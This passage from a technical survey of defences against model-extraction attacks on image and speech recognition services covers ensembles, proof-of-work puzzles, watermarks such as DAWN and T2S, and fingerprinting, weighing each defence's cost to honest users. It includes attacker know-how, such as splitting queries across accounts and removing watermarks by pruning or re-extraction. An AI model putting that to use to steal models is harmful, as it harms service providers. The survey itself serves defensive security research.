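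Mei and colleagues argue that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to get around D-ADD, because D-ADD needs only a few queries to classify an account. They base this on millions of queries per attack, although their own Knockoff Nets clone needed only 50,000. If each account could send 16 queries before D-ADD reacted, the 50,000-query attack would need 3,125 accounts. An attacker with a pre-trained clone who needed 1,000 queries would need 63.

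### MISLEADER's ensembles

A provider can also replace its original model with models that are harder to copy. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an ensemble, a group of models whose probabilities the service averages before it answers. This defense doesn't depend on identifying attackers, so it can't flag an honest user by mistake, and it also applies to attackers whose photographs look like other users'.

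The ensemble contains three networks of different designs. During the training of each one, a simulated attacker trains a clone on its answers to altered training pictures, which have been cropped, flipped or recoloured. The network then adjusts its own weights to reduce:

loss = (difference from the original on real pictures) − λ × (difference from the clone on altered pictures)

The first part keeps the network's answers close to the original's. The second, weighted by λ, rewards the network when the clone fails to match it. Using three different designs also helps because, in Cheng and colleagues' tests, a clone copied a single network best when both had the same design, and an attacker can't match all three designs at once.

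Cheng and colleagues tested MISLEADER against two data-free attacks. The table shows the accuracy of the most successful type of clone in each case.

| Original | Answers | Queries | No defence | MISLEADER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels | 20 million | 87.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 8 million | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft labels | 200 million | 58.7% | 15.3% |
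| CIFAR-100 | Hard labels | 10 million | 72.6% | 55.8% |

Honest customers lost no accuracy on clean test pictures. The ensemble scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, against 94.9% for the original, and 78.2% on CIFAR-100, against 76.7%. This is plausible because averaging several models often improves accuracy. However, the networks were also trained to be hard to imitate on cropped and recoloured pictures, which resemble those a dashboard camera sends at dusk. The clean-picture results don't show whether customers who send such pictures get worse answers.

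MISLEADER was most effective against an attacker who needs soft labels and millions of queries, whom a provider can probably notice from the traffic volume anyway. Cheng and colleagues also report that MISLEADER did better than other defences against Knockoff Nets, often by more than five percentage points. They leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### Making the customer's computer work

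A service can leave its answers unchanged but require more computation to obtain them. Dziedzic and colleagues do this with calibrated proof of work, which requires the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives each answer. The puzzles get harder if the customer's queries seem to reveal an unusual amount about the original model.

To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider divides the training data into parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers for digits and 50 for CIFAR-10. Every teacher labels each queried picture. The estimate is low when all the teachers agree, because the answer then depends little on any particular part of the training data, and high when their labels are closely split. The calculation comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what someone can learn about individual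 training examples.

One part of the calculation is the probability that random noise added to the votes would change the winner. If n* teachers vote for the winning class and nᵢ for another class i, this probability is at most:

½ × the sum of erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ) over all the other classes

Here σ is the amount of noise and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its input grows from 0. With 50 teachers and σ = 2, a vote of 48 for "stop" and 2 for "yield" gives a probability of practically zero. A vote of 26 to 24 gives ½ × erfc(0.5), or 24%, so that photograph costs the customer much more.

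The puzzle is based on HashCash. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer has to find an ending that makes the string's hash begin with k zero bits. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that nobody can predict without calculating it, so the computer has to try endings one by one. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so a solution takes 2^k tries on average. Ten zero bits take about 1,000 tries and twenty take about a million. The server can check the solution by calculating a single hash.

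To set k, the server compares the customer's total cost so far with the total expected from a legitimate user after the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the intended solving time is proportional to 1.0075^x. A difference of 100 roughly doubles the time, and a difference of 1,000 multiplies it by about 1,760.

### Who pays for the puzzles

Dziedzic and colleagues describe the overhead as up to two times for legitimate users and up to 100 times for attackers. Their measurements vary much more than these figures suggest. The "ordinary user" rows in the table are for a simulated legitimate customer.

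| Original | Queries from | Number | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Increase | Clone's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Ordinary user | 10,000 | 74 | 84 | 1.1 times | 98.4% |
| Digits | Semi-supervised attack | 8,000 | 59 | 67 | 1.1 times | 99.5% |
| Digits | Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 | 21,283 | 289 times | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
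| CIFAR-10 | Semi-supervised attack | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian-based augmentation | 9,000 | 148 | 200 | 1.3 times | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 174 times | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data-free extraction | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 9 times | 87.2% |

The semi-supervised attack produced the best clone of each classifier, and the puzzles hardly slowed it down. Its pictures resembled the training data, so the teacher models' predictions matched one another as often as they did on an ordinary user's pictures. The camera maker with real street footage would therefore spend little more time on the puzzles than any other customer.

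Even the slowest attacks may not be expensive. In the 30,000-query Knockoff Nets attack, solving the puzzles took about 24 hours, and that much computer time would cost very little. The attacker could also use faster hardware or, as Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge, divide the puzzles among several computers. An honest customer with an old computer would wait longer than average.

The method also relies on a narrow definition of an honest customer. In the experiments, legitimate users sent random pictures from the same source as the training data, which the haulage company with infrared cameras would not do. On CIFAR-10, 9,000 Knockoff Nets queries had a total cost only 18% higher than an ordinary user's, but the puzzles made them take 161 times as long. An honest customer whose queries had the same total cost would presumably face a similar delay.

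The formula has two other problems for honest customers. It uses the total difference, so a customer whose pictures are always slightly unusual moves further from the expected total with every query and eventually gets very hard puzzles. It also ignores the direction of the difference, so a customer who sends unusually clear pictures, on which the teachers nearly always agree, would get harder puzzles too, even though those queries reveal less than average.

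Attackers can make the puzzles easier by using several accounts. If one account reaches a difference of 1,000, its last puzzle takes about 1,760 times as long as it would at zero. If ten accounts share the queries equally, each reaches a difference of only 100, and their last puzzles take about twice as long as at zero. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing each puzzle's difficulty on the individual query instead of the account's total, but leave this for future work. That would remove the advantage of extra accounts, but honest customers would also get a harder puzzle for every difficult photograph.

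### Delay, storage and staff

The next table compares the computing resources these methods use. The measurements come from different computers and mostly from small networks, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Added delay per query | What the provider stores | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels or rounding | Practically none | Nothing | None |
| MAD and ModelGuard-W | Significant | Nothing about the customer | MAD needs a substitute for the clone |
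| ModelGuard-S | Very small | Representative answers | None |
| Adaptive misinformation | Small | Nothing about the customer | Retrain the original and train a second model |
| QUEEN | 2.5 to 4.6 milliseconds in total | Positions of informative queries | About three minutes for CIFAR-10 |
| D-ADD | Under 5 milliseconds | 64 KB per account for 64 queries | Calculate statistics for each class |
| Proof of work | 1 to 4 milliseconds for an ordinary user | One number per account | Train 50 to 250 teachers |
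| MISLEADER | No figure reported | Nothing about the customer | Train three networks against simulated attackers |

Tang and colleagues give response times only in a chart, whose scale goes up to 400 milliseconds for some classifiers. QUEEN's figure is the total time to process a query, while the proof-of-work figure is the average extra time in the ordinary-user experiments. MISLEADER runs three networks for each picture, so it needs more computing power than a single network of similar size, though running them in parallel could limit the delay.

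For 100,000 accounts, D-ADD would need about 6.4 GB of storage and PRADA about 3 TB. Proof of work would need less than a megabyte for its running totals.

Storing queries takes up space, and it also raises privacy concerns when customers send faces or voices. PRADA would have to keep photographs of people who may never have heard of the provider. D-ADD stores the network's features instead of the pictures, but for a face recognizer those features may be much the same as embeddings, which can identify a person. Researchers have also reconstructed faces from embeddings, so deleting the photographs doesn't make the remaining data anonymous. Voice recordings reveal what people said as well as who they are. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping only the latest few queries, but staff would then have less evidence when reviewing an alarm.

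The papers on these responses measure computing time but not the staff time spent on reviews, which could easily cost more. If each review took 15 minutes, the 118 alarms from a single check would take about 30 hours. The roughly 2,980 accounts flagged after thirty independent checks would take 745 hours, about a month's work for four or five full-time employees. Reviewers would also have to look at customers' pictures or listen to their recordings, which would further reduce customers' privacy.

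### Services where wrong answers are dangerous

The papers measure harm to users mainly as lost accuracy on standard image collections. This measure counts a mislabelled bird and a mislabelled stop sign as equally serious. For some recognition services, a single deliberately wrong answer could do more harm than a copied model.

Suppose a hospital uses a service to assess photographs of skin, and a monitor mistakes the photographs from its unusual camera for an attack. If the service responds with random labels, a doctor could read that a melanoma is harmless. Hard labels can also cause harm. If the original model gives "harmless" 0.51 and "melanoma" 0.48, the hospital can send the patient to a specialist if it sees the probabilities, but may not if it sees only "harmless".

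In access control, false answers can lock out an employee or admit a stranger. If a face recognition service returned random similarity scores between 0 and 100 to a customer it suspected of cloning its model, and that customer's door opened at 80 or above, about one stranger in five would get in.

A driving system that chose at random among 43 traffic signs would be wrong almost 98% of the time. Delays can be dangerous too. With proof of work, the 9,000 Knockoff Nets queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier took an average of 2.7 seconds each. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 75 metres in that time.

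In all three cases, an open refusal is safer than a false answer because it shows that the service has stopped working, so the hospital can ask a doctor, the employer can call a guard, and the car can warn its driver. A refusal also reveals to an attacker that the provider has noticed something, but for these services that is probably worth accepting.

Even if the provider gives wrong answers only to accounts that it is certain are copying, those answers could reach people who know nothing about the copying. The camera maker, for example, may use the same account to copy the model and to read signs for the drivers who buy its cameras, so random labels meant to spoil the clone could also reach those drivers.

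## Watermarks that a clone inherits

A provider can also watermark its recognizer by training it to give deliberately wrong answers that no other model would give. If a suspect model repeats those answers, it probably learned them from the provider.

### Trigger sets

The usual watermark for a recognizer is a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs with unusual labels. Suppose the traffic-sign provider takes 100 abstract paintings and assigns a sign to each at random, so painting 17 might be labeled "no entry". It then trains the recognizer on the paintings and its road-sign photographs. To test a suspect model, the provider sends it the paintings. A 43-class model that was never trained on them should give the assigned label for two or three by chance, while a marked model should do so for nearly all.

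Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used 100 abstract images as triggers, each with an assigned label. Their marked models gave the assigned label for all 100, while unmarked models did so for 7 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100. Because a large network has room to memorize a hundred exceptions, the watermark had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, which rose from 93.4% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 74.0% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100.

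In the same year, Jialong Zhang and colleagues proposed other kinds of triggers, including genuine pictures with a word or a patch stamped on them. For example, the provider could put a small white square in the corner of stop-sign photographs and label them "speed limit 50". The provider can make as many of these triggers as it needs. But the stamp is also a backdoor, a hidden way to make the recognizer fail. Anyone who knew about it could try sticking a white square on a real stop sign. A random label on one painting is much less dangerous.

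### Copied weights and copied answers

Adi and colleagues were mainly concerned about customers who buy a network and pass it on. Such a copy has the original's weights, so it also has the watermark. In their tests, the mark usually survived further training. After they retrained marked models on a different collection of photographs, models first trained on CIFAR-10 still gave the assigned label for 72 of the 100 triggers, and models first trained on CIFAR-100 did so for 62. Marks included from the start of training lasted better than marks added to a finished model.

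In an extraction attack, by contrast, the clone starts with its own weights and learns only from the answers the attacker collects. The camera maker sends only street photographs, so it never receives the answer "no entry" for painting 17.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate the problem with a tiny classifier. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner adds a watermark that makes it also answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. If R(z) is z for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, the two models calculate these scores and answer "yes" when the score is above zero:

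original: R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

clone: 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1

| Input | Original's score | Clone's score | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.42 | Both yes |
| (0.3, 0.4) | −0.30 | −0.28 | Both no |
| (0.5, −1), a trigger | 0.50 | −0.52 | Original yes, clone no |

For ordinary inputs, the original's formula simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the clone has learned nearly the same formula. The part that produces the watermark cancels out on every input the attacker queries, so the clone doesn't inherit the watermark, even if the attacker never tried to remove it.

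Real networks show a similar separation. Jia and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, using digits with a white square as triggers, and found that the triggers activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. A larger digit classifier gave the assigned label for almost 100% of the triggers, but its clone did so for only 0.3%.

### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues try to make the original model use the same features for triggers as for ordinary pictures. If the stamped stop signs activate the same neurons as genuine "speed limit 50" signs, a clone that learns to recognize the genuine signs may also learn to misread the stamped ones.

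They measure this overlap with the soft nearest neighbour loss. Take N pictures from two groups, the triggers and the genuine pictures of the class that the triggers are supposed to get. Let xᵢ be the features of picture i at some layer of the network. Then:

SNNL = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log(Aᵢ / Bᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T) over the other pictures in the same group, and Bᵢ is the same sum over all the other pictures. The temperature T determines how much distant pictures count. If a picture's close neighbours all belong to its own group, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are nearly equal, so the logarithm is close to zero. The loss is high when many close neighbours belong to the other group.

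Suppose there are two triggers and two genuine pictures, each with a single feature, and T is 1:

| Triggers | Genuine pictures | SNNL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 4 and 5 | 0.0002 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 3.38 |

The groups are separate in the first row and mixed in the second. Training normally reduces a loss, but here the provider wants this one to be high, so it subtracts it:

total loss = classification loss − κ × (sum of the SNNL over the layers)

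A larger κ ties the triggers more closely to the genuine pictures, but it can also make the network confuse the two. After every few ordinary batches, for which κ is zero, the provider trains the model on one batch that contains triggers. Jia and colleagues estimate that the watermark requires training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

In the tests, an attacker queried each original model with the model's own training inputs and trained a clone on the answers. "Ordinary mark" in the table means the same kind of triggers without the extra loss. The last two columns give trigger success, which is the share of triggers for which the clone gives the assigned label, minus the share for which an unmarked model does.

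| Recognizer | Original's accuracy, ordinary mark | Original's accuracy, entangled | Trigger success in clone, ordinary | Trigger success in clone, entangled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 90.5% | 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken words | 98.1% | 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
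| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

On average, the clones kept 38% of the entangled marks and 6% of the ordinary ones, and entangling lowered the original's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, but the deeper clothing network lost 3.3 points. The mark was weakest on the two CIFAR collections, the closest of these to a commercial image service. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly to deeper networks and harder tasks.

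The spoken-word result is the best evidence here for speech services. The recognizer distinguished ten words. The trigger was either a tone that replaced an eighth of a second of the recording or a pair of squares in its spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time, and the two worked about equally well. But trigger success in the clones had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so a provider could easily get a much weaker watermark than average. A service that returns transcripts would also need a different kind of trigger, because it has no fixed list of classes.

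### DAWN marks the answers

A provider can avoid the problem of unseen triggers by choosing them from the attacker's own queries. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the original model unchanged and puts a small program between it and the customers that replaces a few of the model's answers with wrong ones. If a customer trains a clone on these answers, the clone learns the wrong ones too.

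For each photograph, DAWN goes through these steps:

1. It combines the photograph with a secret key and calculates a hash, a fixed-length number that nobody without the key can predict.
2. It compares the first half of the hash with a threshold. If hash values ran from 0 to 999,999 and the provider wanted to mark 0.5% of queries, it would mark those below 5,000.
3. For a marked photograph, it uses the second half of the hash to rearrange the highest probabilities. "Stop" 0.90 and "yield" 0.06 might become "stop" 0.06 and "yield" 0.90.
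4. It records the photograph and the wrong answer as part of that customer's trigger set.

The same photograph always produces the same hash, so repeating a query doesn't reveal the mark. But a slightly altered photograph would normally produce a different hash, so an attacker could make small alterations and look for answers that change. Szyller and colleagues therefore propose hashing a simplified version of the features from a middle layer of the original model, which should stay the same after small alterations. In a test on digits, this protected more than 85% of the triggers when the alterations were small. In their other experiments, they hash the picture itself.

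Szyller and colleagues ran two kinds of extraction attack, one using mostly generated queries and the other using unrelated photographs. On the larger of two traffic-sign classifiers, the clone was 97.7% accurate and repeated all of the wrong answers. On the smaller one, it was 61.4% accurate and repeated 98.2% of them. Across all six classifiers, the clones repeated between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers. These answers seldom made a clone less accurate, but the accuracy of one digit classifier's clone fell from 95% to 79%.

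### What 250 wrong answers mean to an honest customer

DAWN doesn't try to distinguish attackers from honest customers, so both receive deliberately wrong answers. At a rate of 0.5%, a customer who sends 50,000 photographs gets about 250 such answers. If the original model is 95% accurate, it would have misclassified about 12 of those 250 photographs anyway. DAWN therefore adds about 238 mistakes to the roughly 2,500 the customer would already receive, which lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.5%.

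But these mistakes are worse than the average figure suggests. A recognizer usually fails on signs that are dark, distant or half hidden, and often with low confidence. DAWN chooses photographs regardless of difficulty and gives the wrong sign the high probability that the original model gave the right one. A customer who has a person check every answer with a probability below 0.7 would miss the example above, where a clear stop sign gets 0.90 for "yield".

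Taking more photographs may not help either. A car that photographs a stop sign 30 times could normally overcome one wrong answer by going with the majority. But if DAWN hashes simplified features to hide the marks from an attacker, it may treat several of the 30 pictures as the same one and return the same wrong answer for all of them. For the hospital or the automatic door, even one wrong answer in 200 would be hard to justify.

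The provider can choose a lower rate if it expects attackers to need many queries. Szyller and colleagues calculated that, for a traffic-sign classifier, a provider with a million customers would need 47 triggers for an extremely strict statistical test. At a rate of 0.047%, an attacker who sends 100,000 queries receives 47 triggers, and the customer with 50,000 photographs would receive only 23 or 24 wrong answers.

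However, an attacker with a pre-trained network may need only 1,000 queries. To put 47 triggers among those, the provider would have to falsify 4.7% of all answers, including 2,350 of the honest customer's 50,000. That would nearly double the number of mistakes. A less demanding test would need fewer triggers, but falsifying only 0.5% of answers would give the attacker about five, which is a weak basis for an accusation.

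### Telling customers apart

DAWN can help identify the account behind a clone, because customers who send different photographs get different triggers. If the suspect model repeats the wrong answers given to the camera maker's account but not those given to other accounts, it probably learned from the camera maker's queries. A trigger set built into the original model can't distinguish between accounts, because every clone inherits the same set.

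The link is weaker if two customers send the same public photographs. DAWN's answer depends on the photograph and the provider's key, not on the customer, so both customers would receive the same wrong answers for those photographs.

Splitting queries among accounts gives each account fewer triggers, though the total stays the same. If 20 accounts share 50,000 queries, each has 12 or 13 of the 250 triggers. Five employees who send 200 photographs each would have about one trigger apiece. A provider that has already linked the accounts can pool their triggers. Otherwise, it has to raise the trigger rate in proportion to the number of accounts it wants to identify, which gives all its honest customers more wrong answers.

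DAWN also requires the provider to keep the marked photographs. Szyller and colleagues estimate that a million customers' trigger sets would take up a few terabytes at most. This is much less than PRADA would need for the same number of customers. But a face or speech service would still have to store some people's pictures or recordings for years in case a clone appears.

### T2S rehearses the theft

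An alternative is to simulate the copying before releasing the model. *T2S*, short for "Tuning to Survive" (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains a simulated clone on the original's answers, checks whether the clone has inherited the watermark, and adjusts the original until the clone does.

The provider first trains one recognizer with a trigger set and another without. The marked one is the future original, and the other is the starting point for the simulated clone. T2S then repeats three steps:

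1. The simulated clone looks at ordinary training pictures and adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the original's.
2. T2S shows the triggers to the simulated clone and measures how far its answers are from the assigned labels.
3. T2S calculates how a change in the original's weights would have altered the clone's adjustment in step 1, and changes the original so that the next clone would do better on the triggers.

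Write θ_T for the original's weights, θ_S for the simulated clone's, and λ and μ for the sizes of their adjustments:

θ_S ← θ_S − λ × (gradient of the difference between the two models' answers)

θ_T ← θ_T − μ × (gradient of the clone's trigger loss + α × gradient of the original's classification loss)

The number α controls how much the original's ordinary accuracy counts. The trigger gradient in the second line is unusual because T2S computes it from the clone's loss but uses it to adjust the original's weights.

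In a toy version, each model has one weight and gives the assigned label when that weight is 1. The original's weight is t = 0.5 and the clone's is s = 0. With λ = 0.1, the clone moves a tenth of the way towards the original, to s′ = 0.9s + 0.1t = 0.05. If the clone's trigger loss is ½(s′ − 1)², the gradient with respect to t is (s′ − 1) × 0.1 = −0.095, so increasing t would reduce that loss. The factor of 0.1 appears because the original can influence the clone only through its answers. In a real network, the same calculation needs second derivatives, which use a lot of memory.

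SSW, an earlier design published in 2023, also uses a simulated clone, but it changes the triggers to suit the clone and then retrains the original model on them. T2S keeps the triggers fixed. In most of its experiments, the triggers were 500 pictures with an added pattern. The provider computed the pattern from the features of one class, such as "truck", and labelled the pictures as another, such as "frog".

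### How much of the T2S mark survived

Mei and colleagues tested T2S on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The watermark lowered the original model's accuracy by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points respectively. Unmarked models gave the assigned label for fewer than 1% of the triggers.

The attacker sent 50,000 pictures from the original model's training set, or 20 million generated pictures in the data-free attack. The table shows how often the triggers worked in the clones. "Stamped" is one of the designs by Jialong Zhang and colleagues, and the SSW figures are for the version that did better in these tests.

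| Watermark | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels | CIFAR-10, data-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stamped | 1% | 0% | 35% | 0% | 85% |
| Entangled | 15% | 1% | 51% | 4% | 87% |
| SSW | 90% | 72% | 93% | 35% | 100% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 69% | 100% |

Even the stamped watermark usually survived the data-free attack, probably because generated pictures elicit behaviour from the original that natural photographs never do, including its response to the triggers. An attacker with good photographs is therefore harder to catch with an ordinary watermark than one without them, as is also true with a query monitor.

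Hard labels weakened every watermark in the tests on CIFAR with real pictures. The small probabilities seem to carry much of the watermark, as well as much of the information that makes copying easy. A provider that returns only hard labels to slow down attackers may therefore destroy an entangled watermark in the attackers' clones. The T2S watermark weakened much less, though its success rate still fell from 95% to 69% on CIFAR-100.

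T2S also worked when the attacker queried with other pictures or trained a different type of network. When the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 pictures, the trigger success rate was 99.8%. The rate was 81% when the clone was a small transformer, which has a very different design, though that clone was only 71% accurate.

The comparison with older watermarks may be somewhat too favourable to T2S. In a separate test, Mei and colleagues left out the rehearsal and trained the original on unrelated pictures with a chosen label. With soft labels, 52% of these triggers survived on CIFAR-10 and 53% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15% and 51% for entangled watermarks in the main comparison. The choice of triggers evidently matters a great deal, and better choices might have improved the older methods' results. Rehearsal still made a clear difference, raising survival from 52% to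 94% for the unrelated pictures and from 4% to 99.9% for the patterned triggers.

The loss of accuracy also depends on which classes are chosen. Over all pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, the marked originals averaged 88.3% accuracy, 1.7 percentage points below the unmarked model. The loss of 0.5 points was for one pair. Marking "cat" features as "dog" gave the lowest trigger success in a clone, 78%, so a provider should try several pairs before it releases the model.

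The rehearsal takes little computation for a small network. One pass through CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on a single graphics card, and the standard setting used three passes. The bigger uncertainty is how well T2S would work against an attacker who trains a pre-trained clone on the original's answers to 1,000 photographs. Such a clone gets most of its features from pre-training and sees one-fiftieth as many of the original's answers as the clones in these tests.

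### Removing or weakening the mark

An attacker who suspects a watermark can alter the clone after training it. Pruning removes the neurons or weights that seem least important. Quantization stores the weights less precisely. In a second extraction, the attacker trains another clone on the first one's answers, hoping the watermark won't carry over. The last column describes the effect on the clone's accuracy, except in the traffic-sign row.

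| Watermark | What happened to the clone | Trigger success afterwards | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entangled | Pruning | Below 20% only after heavy pruning | Falls by over 40 points before that |
| Entangled | Pruning half the neurons, then retraining | About 20% | Little |
| Entangled, traffic signs | Retraining the last layers on American signs | Unchanged | 98.3% on the American signs |
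| T2S, CIFAR-10 | Second extraction | 99.9% | Almost none |
| T2S | Quantization to 4 bits | Over 95% | Sharp fall |
| T2S | Pruning up to half the weights | Almost unchanged | Almost none |

To check for the mark in the traffic-sign experiment, Jia and colleagues had to replace the retrained model's last layer so that it could again return the original model's classes. A provider that can only send pictures to a rival's service can't do this, so the result is less useful for testing from outside.

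According to Szyller and colleagues, an attacker with unlimited natural pictures can erase DAWN's mark without reducing accuracy, through a second extraction or further training, but an attacker with few pictures cannot. They regard a shortage of pictures as the normal case, though the camera maker is an exception because it has years of street footage.

Ordinary training choices can also weaken the watermark. DAWN depends on the clone memorizing isolated mistakes, and some common techniques discourage memorization. In a test with 250 triggers, one such technique reduced trigger success on a small CIFAR-10 network from 92% to 25%, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. Larger networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs kept the watermark in every such test, with at least 70% of the triggers still working.

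Training a clone partly on correct labels from another source also weakens the watermark. When Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on both the original's answers and the true labels, T2S's trigger success was 74% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. They were studying how an owner might compress its own model, but a competitor that has labelled its own photographs would train a clone in a similar way.

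An attacker can filter before or after training the clone. Before training, the attacker can try to discard odd answers. Szyller and colleagues tested a method that groups training pictures by how a network responds to them. It found 67 of 250 DAWN triggers on average but also threw out 26% of the good pictures, so it worked no better than discarding pictures at random. The triggers were ordinary photographs with unrelated wrong answers, so they had nothing in common for the method to detect.

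Afterwards, the owner of the clone can refuse to give normal answers to unusual pictures. On clothing images, two standard detectors recognized 99.9% and 93% of the entangled triggers. They also mistook ordinary pictures for triggers, which lowered the clone's accuracy by 7.0 and 8.6 percentage points. The owner might not accept that loss, but better detectors, such as those that providers use as query monitors, could reduce it.

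Attackers who know how a watermark is designed do more damage. When Jia and colleagues let an attacker guess which two classes the entangled mark connected, a correct guess reduced trigger success on clothing images from 49% to 6%, while a wrong guess reduced it to 23%. The 43 classes of traffic sign form 1,806 ordered pairs, so finding the right one by guessing would take many attempts, but the mark would be ruined if the pair leaked.

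Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, report a more general removal attack that lowered watermark success by at least 88.79% across existing benchmarks. It exploits how individual triggers distort the boundaries between classes. Their own watermark relies on features of a whole class instead. T2S is newer, but the removal tests Mei and colleagues describe are second extraction, quantization and pruning, which provide little evidence of how it would withstand an attack aimed specifically at watermarks.

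*ComMark* (2025) presents a watermark that uses compressed pictures as triggers, and tests it with hard labels, unfamiliar query pictures and clones of a different design. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) introduces TwinMark, another watermark meant to pass from one model to the next through the first model's answers. With so many new marks and removal methods, a provider should repeat the extraction and removal tests on its own recognizer instead of relying on a published survival rate.

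### Choosing a watermark

For the traffic-sign service, T2S is probably the better choice if the provider can retrain its model, because the model would give deliberately wrong answers only to triggers that customers never send. DAWN is suitable if the provider can't retrain or needs to know which customer made the clone, as long as customers can tolerate occasional wrong answers. A provider could use both, but the tests above don't show whether the marks would interfere with each other.

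A face service that compares two photographs could not use either method unchanged, because its model has no classes to mislabel. The service would have to train the model to give false similarity scores for secret pairs of faces, and a leaked pair might let one person pass as another.

The survival figures in the table are for clones trained on real pictures or, for DAWN, on a mixture of real and generated ones.

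| Watermark | Retraining needed | Tells customers apart | Accuracy lost, percentage points | Trigger success in clones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary trigger set | Yes | No | Up to 0.7 | 0–53% |
| Entangled | Yes, with 1.5 to 2 times the data | No | 0.8 on average, up to 3.3 | 15–66% in most tests, 1–10% with hard labels |
| DAWN | No | Yes, if their queries differ | 0.03–0.5, more against attacks with few queries | 71–100% |
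| T2S | Yes, a short extra stage | No | 0.1–0.5, or 1.7 averaged over class pairs | 94–99.9% with soft labels, 69–98% with hard labels |

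## Fingerprints taken from the original model

A provider can take a fingerprint from its original model after the copying has happened, whereas a watermark works only if the provider added it before the attacker collected the answers. If a suspicious rival appears today, the provider can still take a fingerprint even if the copying happened a year ago, as long as it kept the model file from that time. Fingerprinting doesn't require the provider to retrain the model or give anyone a wrong answer.

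Fingerprinting also avoids the loss of accuracy that a watermark can cause. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) cites a case in which just 20 watermark pictures lowered a classifier's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) measured a loss of four points with the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10.

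### Why shared mistakes aren't enough

It is hard to find behaviour that clones share but independent models don't. Ordinary photographs are little help because even independent models usually agree on them. For example, the traffic-sign model and an independent one might each be 95% accurate and disagree on only 8% of photographs.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, propose a simple alternative, which is to send the suspect only pictures that the original misreads. Suppose the original has accuracy a, the independent model has accuracy b, and they disagree on a share δ of ordinary pictures. Among the original's mistakes, the share on which the independent model gives a different answer is at least:

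(δ − (1 − b)) / (1 − a)

In the example, this is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.05, or 60%. When the original is right, the two models can disagree only if the independent one is wrong, which happens on at most 5% of all photographs. The other disagreements, on at least 3% of all photographs, must come from the 5% that the original misreads.

But clones repeated only 19% to 51% of the original's mistakes in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, and by the formula, the independent traffic-sign model could repeat up to 40%. More elaborate fingerprints use pictures or measurements chosen to separate clones from independent models more clearly. The table lists four of them.

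| Fingerprint | Pictures sent to the suspect | What the provider compares | Answers needed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPGuard | Pictures near the original's decision boundary | Share of matching labels | Hard labels | 100 |
| Conferrable examples | Altered pictures that fool clones but not independent models | Share of matching labels | Hard labels | 100 |
| SAC | Misread or mixed pictures | How each model's answers relate to one another | Soft labels, or adjusted hard labels | About 50 or more |
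| Dataset inference | Training pictures and other pictures, with growing noise | Distances to the decision boundary | Hard labels | Under 30,000 for 100 pictures |

### Pictures near the decision boundary

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's two highest-scoring classes tie. Two models can be equally accurate and still have boundaries in different places, so Cao and colleagues use pictures close to the original model's boundary as a fingerprint.

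IPGuard starts with a training photograph, such as a stop sign, and chooses another class as the target, usually the one the original considers least likely. It then adjusts the pixels to reduce this loss, where Z stands for the original's raw score for a class:

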